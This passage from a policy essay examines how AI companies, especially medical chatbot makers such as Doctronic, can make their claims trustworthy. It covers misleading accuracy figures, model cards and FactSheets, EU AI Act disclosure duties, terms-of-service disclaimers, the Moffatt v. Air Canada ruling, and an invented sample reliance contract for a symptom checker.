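Penalties for false claims work differently because an honest company pays nothing. They can add credibility to a claim that any company could make, such as an accuracy figure. Lying becomes unprofitable when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. If lying is worth 5 and regulators catch one liar in ten, the penalty has to exceed 50. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models developers and users over time, reaches a similar conclusion about safety rules. When the expected punishment is smaller than the cost of complying, developers drift towards unsafe systems, and users may keep adopting them.

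A damaged reputation is also a penalty, but it doesn't always deter false claims. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) models sellers who can certify their own goods, pay a third party to do so, or claim nothing. Self-certification distinguishes good sellers from bad ones only up to a certain value, beyond which a bad seller gains enough from being believed to risk its reputation. A company's own word may therefore be adequate for a cheap product but not for a lucrative medical one.

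Utah law allows agreements like Doctronic's to include restitution to users and civil fines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a company that breaks its obligations must first answer questions and propose a remedy. If it has no adequate plan, it loses the agreement and faces the ordinary licensing rules again. The agreement also leaves patients free to sue. Losing the right to operate could hurt a start-up more than a modest fine. But the threat works only if the state finds the breach, and much of its information comes from the company's own monthly reports.

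### True statements that mislead

None of these measures catches a company that misleads people without lying. Under the heading "Accurate Answers", Doctronic reports on its website that its AI's treatment plans agreed with those of board-certified clinicians in 99.2% of 500 real cases. The figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), which both of the company's founders co-wrote. The cases were consecutive urgent-care visits by telephone or online, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinicians' in only 81% of them.

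The AI could agree with clinicians on treatment in 99.2% of cases but on diagnosis in only 81% because different minor illnesses often call for the same treatment. The lower figure does not necessarily count against the AI. When experts reviewed the cases in which the AI and the clinician disagreed, they preferred the AI in 36.1% and the clinician in 9.3%. But neither agreement figure measures accuracy, since the AI and the clinician can make the same mistake. A patient who saw only the 99.2% would get a different impression from one who saw only the 81%.

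The study also tested a different task from the one Utah allowed. An AI that renews blood-pressure prescriptions needs to notice a new side effect or a dangerous combination of drugs, which the study's 500 urgent-care visits did not directly test. Even so, the results persuaded the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). By the time Nolan reported it, the company's claim was that the AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, with no mention of urgent care.

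A company can also choose among several true figures. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested Doctorina, a different product with a similar name, on 150 primary care cases. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 82.0% of cases, compared with 57.0% for physicians. Counting matches with the listed alternative diagnoses as well raised the scores to 97.3% and 85.0%. An advertiser could quote 97.3% to show the highest score, or the first comparison to show the largest lead over physicians, which is 25 percentage points instead of 12.3.

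Official involvement can mislead in a similar way. Utah's agreement with Doctronic states that it is not an endorsement or approval of the company's use of AI, and forbids the company to mention it in advertising without written permission. These are sensible precautions, because people tend to assume that authorities know best. But the state's own press release, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called the pilot the first "state-approved program" of its kind. A patient could easily take that phrase to mean that the state had approved the product, when it had approved an experiment.

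About three months into Utah's Doctronic pilot, the state reported that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also explains that a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, so the record does not show how the AI would perform alone. The page also says that outside testers had found vulnerabilities and that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. A patient who saw only "no serious incidents" would not have this context.

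The number of cases matters too. Doctronic planned for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine before the AI handled that category by itself, and then to check a random 10%. Even if doctors found no serious errors in those 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 divided by 250, the usual upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, 20,000 renewals would include about 240 serious errors. By October 2026 the pilot included other companies and had attracted two large health systems (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*), so a patient who learns that an app belongs to the programme still needs to know which stage of review that app has reached.

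Liao and Sundar's calibration condition catches such cases because it concerns what people conclude, not only whether the statement is true. Doctronic could show patients its 99.2% figure and ask how often they expect the AI to renew a prescription correctly. If most answer "about 99 times in 100", the figure has misled them. The company could then try a fuller version: "In 500 urgent-care visits, our AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 496 times. We ran this study ourselves. It did not test prescription renewals." If patients then say they don't know how good the AI is at renewals, they have understood the evidence.

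## Stating what a system can be relied on for

A company that honestly describes a study to patients tells them what it has tested, but does not commit itself to anything. Contractual trust is the belief that a system will keep a particular contract, so someone has to state the contract. Jacovi and colleagues suggested that developers could do this with documents they already write about their models. The researchers matched these documents to the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI and found gaps. None covered human oversight, for example, or a fallback plan for when a system fails.

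The woman with chest pain would need to learn from such a statement whether it applies to her and how often the app gets cases like hers wrong. Someone would also have to be accountable if the app did worse than stated.

### What developers choose to publish

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page document with each trained model. Researchers had been finding biases in commercial systems, such as more frequent errors on darker-skinned women, only after the systems were in use. A model card lists the model's version, the tasks and users its developers had in mind, and the uses they consider out of scope. It also gives test results for different groups of people.

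The out-of-scope entry was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One example is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). A programmer can easily check whether a text is too short. But developers can define the intended use as broadly as they like, and the format has no entry for who is responsible when the model fails.

Some exclusions are too vague to be useful. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) quotes the card for Falcon-180B, an open language model, which puts "production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" out of scope. After almost any accident, the developer could reply that the user's assessment had been inadequate. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a more useful entry that lists known problems the producer cannot or will not fix. Its example is a language model with no protection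 against prompt injection (input text that makes a model ignore its instructions). A hospital reading this entry would know it had to add the protection itself.

Developers can also delegate the writing to a language model. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) covers a model's main uses, expected users and possible misuses. A language model may well fill this in more thoroughly than a busy engineer. But a list of intended uses should record a decision, which someone at the company still has to make and stand by.

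*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM Research, proposed something closer to a contract. It was modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements, often after testing it in-house. A FactSheet would describe a complete AI service, because a service can combine many models, and components that are safe individually can be unsafe together. It would cover the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins, along with how the service might respond in untested situations.

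Arnold and colleagues did not want performance measures to be chosen by suppliers, who could pick flattering ones. If the industry defined each measure precisely, customers could repeat the tests and might not need an outside tester. That could work for software developers, whom they expected to be the main customers, but patients cannot rerun the tests. A declaration of conformity also needs a standard, and Arnold and colleagues accepted that suppliers, customers and standards bodies would have to agree on one first. They note that American manufacturers can often vouch for their own consumer products but must send children's products to an approved laboratory. Symptom checkers seem to need outside testing too.

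OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies publish reports, often called system cards, with their main models. These reports are written for specialists and focus on safety tests, such as whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A system card may include the model's score on a set of medical questions. But an app for patients built on that model may involve different questions and add its own instructions, so the model's score doesn't measure the app's error rate.

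### What the law requires providers to state

The rules for medical devices give the company less discretion. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must state in the instructions what the device is for, when people should not use it, and which patients and users it suits. The manufacturer may not advertise it for other purposes.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. In the definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, a system's intended purpose depends on promotional material as well as on instructions and technical documents. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that include:

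- its intended purpose
- the accuracy that users can expect, how the provider measured it, and what might reduce it
- known or foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people
- any changes the provider has already planned
- the arrangements for human oversight

These instructions are much closer to a contract than a model card is, because the provider must state the system's accuracy. However, they are for "deployers", and Article 3 of the EU AI Act excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes from that term. A hospital that buys a high-risk triage system is entitled to the instructions, while someone using one at home would have to depend on the medical device rules.

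Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes an uneven division of responsibility for this problem between providers and deployers.

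General warnings have done little to help people tell good advice from bad, though a provider might claim that a paragraph in the manual meets the awareness requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests that range from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. In a hospital, such a study could include wrong recommendations in a nurse's practice cases and count how many wrong and how many right recommendations she overrules.

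Neither article applies yet. Both are among the postponed high-risk duties, which will apply to recruitment and credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another delay, because the new dates do not depend on whether technical standards are ready.

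### Terms of service and product pages

Until then, the statement that applies to most chatbot users is the terms of service. OpenAI tells users in its terms that output may be inaccurate, and that they should not rely on it as their only source of facts or a substitute for professional advice. Users must evaluate the output's accuracy themselves. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, records a clause in one version that people use the output at their "sole risk".

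OpenAI's product page, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), is much more inviting. The company offers to help people feel "more informed, prepared, and confident" about their health. They can connect their medical records and ask ChatGPT to help them understand test results, prepare for appointments or compare insurance options. OpenAI says that over 230 million people already ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* reports that marketing material showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms.

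These statements do not strictly contradict each other, since someone can read an explanation of a blood test and then take her questions to a doctor. But a patient may not notice when an explanation amounts to a diagnosis. If the chatbot explains that her result is typical of people who have had a heart attack, she will conclude that she has had one. She cannot learn from the disclaimer how often such explanations are wrong. The disclaimer may matter more to regulators than to patients, because in the EU and the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use.

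One clause in OpenAI's terms seems to conflict with the product page. It forbids using output about a person for decisions that could materially affect that person, including decisions about insurance and medical care. The clause is presumably aimed at organizations such as employers and insurers, but read literally, it would also stop a user from choosing her own insurance with the help OpenAI offers.

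Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant went further. TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs* quotes a version, apparently from 24 October 2025, that describes Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and tells users not to rely on it for important advice. Yet in the same month, Microsoft announced that Copilot would draw on sources such as Harvard Health for medical questions and help people find a suitable doctor.

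The companies cannot reasonably promise that every answer will be right, because chatbots make mistakes and no company can foresee everything people will ask. But OpenAI could keep the same clause if ChatGPT's error rate doubled, so the clause gives users no grounds for any particular level of reliance. It transfers the risk to them without telling them which answers are likely to be wrong. OpenAI's *Service Terms* also tell users of its product for clinicians to verify its information, which doctors are trained to do but most patients are not.

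### A chatbot's promise before a tribunal

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a customer who relied on a chatbot when the correct information was one click away. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid about 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within a week of the first booking, but Air Canada refused the refund.

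Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, he wrote, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. Air Canada had not explained why its policy page was more trustworthy, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a total of $812.02.

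Rivers judged Moffatt's reliance by what a customer could have known at the time, much as Fok and Weld would. By that standard, a customer can reasonably rely on a company's wrong answer even if the company has published the right one elsewhere.

The decision does not settle what effect disclaimers have. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether they protected the airline. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI, and other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision. Moffatt also had an unusually good reason to believe the answer, because Air Canada sets its own refund policy. Someone who asked a general chatbot about the same fare would have a weaker claim.

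### A reliance contract for the symptom checker

The maker of a symptom checker could write a statement that does more than disclaim. The one below is for an invented app, with invented results:

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The app advises you whether to get medical care now or wait. It covers chest pain and rashes. It does not recommend medicines. |
| Users | Adults asking about their own symptoms. |
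| Conditions | Answer every question, and start again if your symptoms change. If you think you need an ambulance, call one, whatever the app advises. |
| Errors on chest pain | In tests of version 4, the app told 10 of 100 people who were having a heart attack to wait. It sent 30 of 100 people with harmless chest pain to hospital. |
| Source | An outside auditor ran the tests in March, using written cases and not real patients. We paid for the tests but could not block the results. The full report is on the auditor's website. |
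| Exclusions | Chest pain if you are pregnant or have had heart disease. The app will ask about both and, if either applies, connect you to a nurse instead of advising you. |
| Changes | The auditor repeats the tests before each update. If the results are worse, the app will tell you before it next gives you advice. |
| Responsibility | We will compensate you if you are harmed because we misstated these results or because the app advised you in a case we exclude. You keep all your other legal rights. |

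The company cannot honestly promise that every answer will be right, so it promises an error rate, which a single patient would find hard to enforce. If the app wrongly tells her to wait, her case alone cannot show that it misses 20 heart attacks in 100 instead of 10. An auditor or regulator with hundreds of cases could show that. The exclusions are easier for her to enforce. If she told the app she was pregnant and it still advised her to wait, the record of that one conversation would prove the breach.

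The error figures also need translating. A woman whom the app has told to wait wants to know how likely it is that she is having a heart attack, and that depends on how common heart attacks are among its users. Take 1,000 users with chest pain:

| | If 50 are having a heart attack | If 200 are having a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks the app misses | 5 | 20 |
| People with harmless pain it tells to wait | 665 | 560 |
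| Heart attacks per 1,000 people told to wait | about 7 | about 34 |

If missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, waiting makes sense only when the figure in the bottom row is below about 20. The same test results would therefore justify following the advice in the first group of users but not in the second. The auditor's written cases cannot show which group of users the app has. Once the company has followed up enough real users, it should replace the test figures with the bottom-row figure, which is the one relevant to the woman's decision.

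### Whether anyone would read it

Hardly anyone reads the statements that companies publish now. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. People take more interest in evidence about a question they have just asked, but Kim and colleagues' participants still seldom opened the source links. The warning icon in *Chat but Verify* showed that noticing a statement may not be enough either.

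None of these studies tested a short contract like the one above, which might work better than a licence agreement. A company could find out by showing the contract to half of a group of testers, then giving all of them some cases that it covers and some that it excludes, in a version of the app that does not enforce the exclusions. If both halves followed the app's advice equally often in the excluded cases, the contract would be protecting only the company.

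A contract can be useful even if users don't read it. A hospital's lawyers may read it before recommending the app to patients, an auditor can test the app against it, and a court can use it to decide whether the company broke its promises.

The patient's safety should not depend on her having read the draft contract, though. Under the contract, the app asks about pregnancy and heart disease, so she does not have to remember the exclusions. Software could apply Mitchell and colleagues' exclusion of short texts in the same way, by counting the tokens and declining a text that is too short. A written warning is a poor substitute for an exclusion that a company can build into the product.

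### Systems whose uses nobody can list

The contract is short because the app does one job. Developers of general chatbots cannot list every use in advance, so some use broad disclaimers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make that response less effective. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. The system would then count as high-risk and be subject to duties such as those in Article 13. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted it.

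The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it may set a high bar. Many providers advertise general-purpose AI for recruitment or legal research, which touch on the Act's high-risk categories. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding.

Such a rule would make a company's advertising match its terms, but it might not change what people do. A company could remove every mention of recruitment from its website while its chatbot still ranked job applicants for anyone who asked, and the exclusion would then have little effect. However, a chatbot that refused every medical question might send people to worse sources.

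A developer could instead list the tasks it has tested. The list could be short even though the possible uses are endless. It might give error rates for explaining common blood tests and for summarizing a standard lease. For any other question, the chatbot would say that the developer has not measured how accurate its answers are. The user could then rely on the chatbot for the tested tasks as far as the results support, and treat its other answers as suggestions to check.

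The chatbot would have to recognize which questions belong to a tested task, and it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions, of which 300 belong to tested tasks, and the chatbot answers 95% of those correctly and 70% of the rest. It displays a "95% accurate" label beside 270 of the 300 questions from tested tasks and, by mistake, beside 70 of the other 700. About 306 of those 340 answers would be right, or 90%. The developer should therefore publish 90%, the accuracy of the answers that carry the label, rather than the 95% from its tests.

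### Statements at the moment of use

According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of a notice at the start of a chat, "You are interacting with an AI system", and suggests periodic reminders in long telephone calls. Providers may leave the notice out when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person that the system is an AI. The woman with chest pain cannot tell from this notice whether to believe the system, but the same space could hold more useful information.

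When a woman reports chest pain, the symptom checker could show only the part of the contract that applies to her: "Tested on adults with chest pain. Not for use in pregnancy or after heart disease." If it advises her to wait, it could add: "Of every 1,000 people with chest pain whom we tell to wait, about 7 are having a heart attack. Call an ambulance if the pain spreads or you become short of breath." If an update had made the app worse, she would learn this before receiving any advice.

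A chatbot could put "We have not measured how accurate our answers on tenancy law are" above its answer about a lease. If that line appeared above most answers, people would probably stop noticing it, as they do with other repeated warnings. Companies may also be reluctant to include it, because the first to admit what it has not tested could look worse than rivals that have tested no more. Legislators could remove that disadvantage by requiring every provider to make the same disclosure, as they did when they required chatbots to be identified as AI.

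Anyone requiring a particular wording should first test it with a version of Jacovi and colleagues' causal test. The test would compare two symptom checkers, one that misses 7 heart attacks in every 1,000 people it tells to wait and another that misses 34, with each using the wording to display its own figure. If people with chest pain were just as willing to wait with the second as with the first, the wording would need to change.
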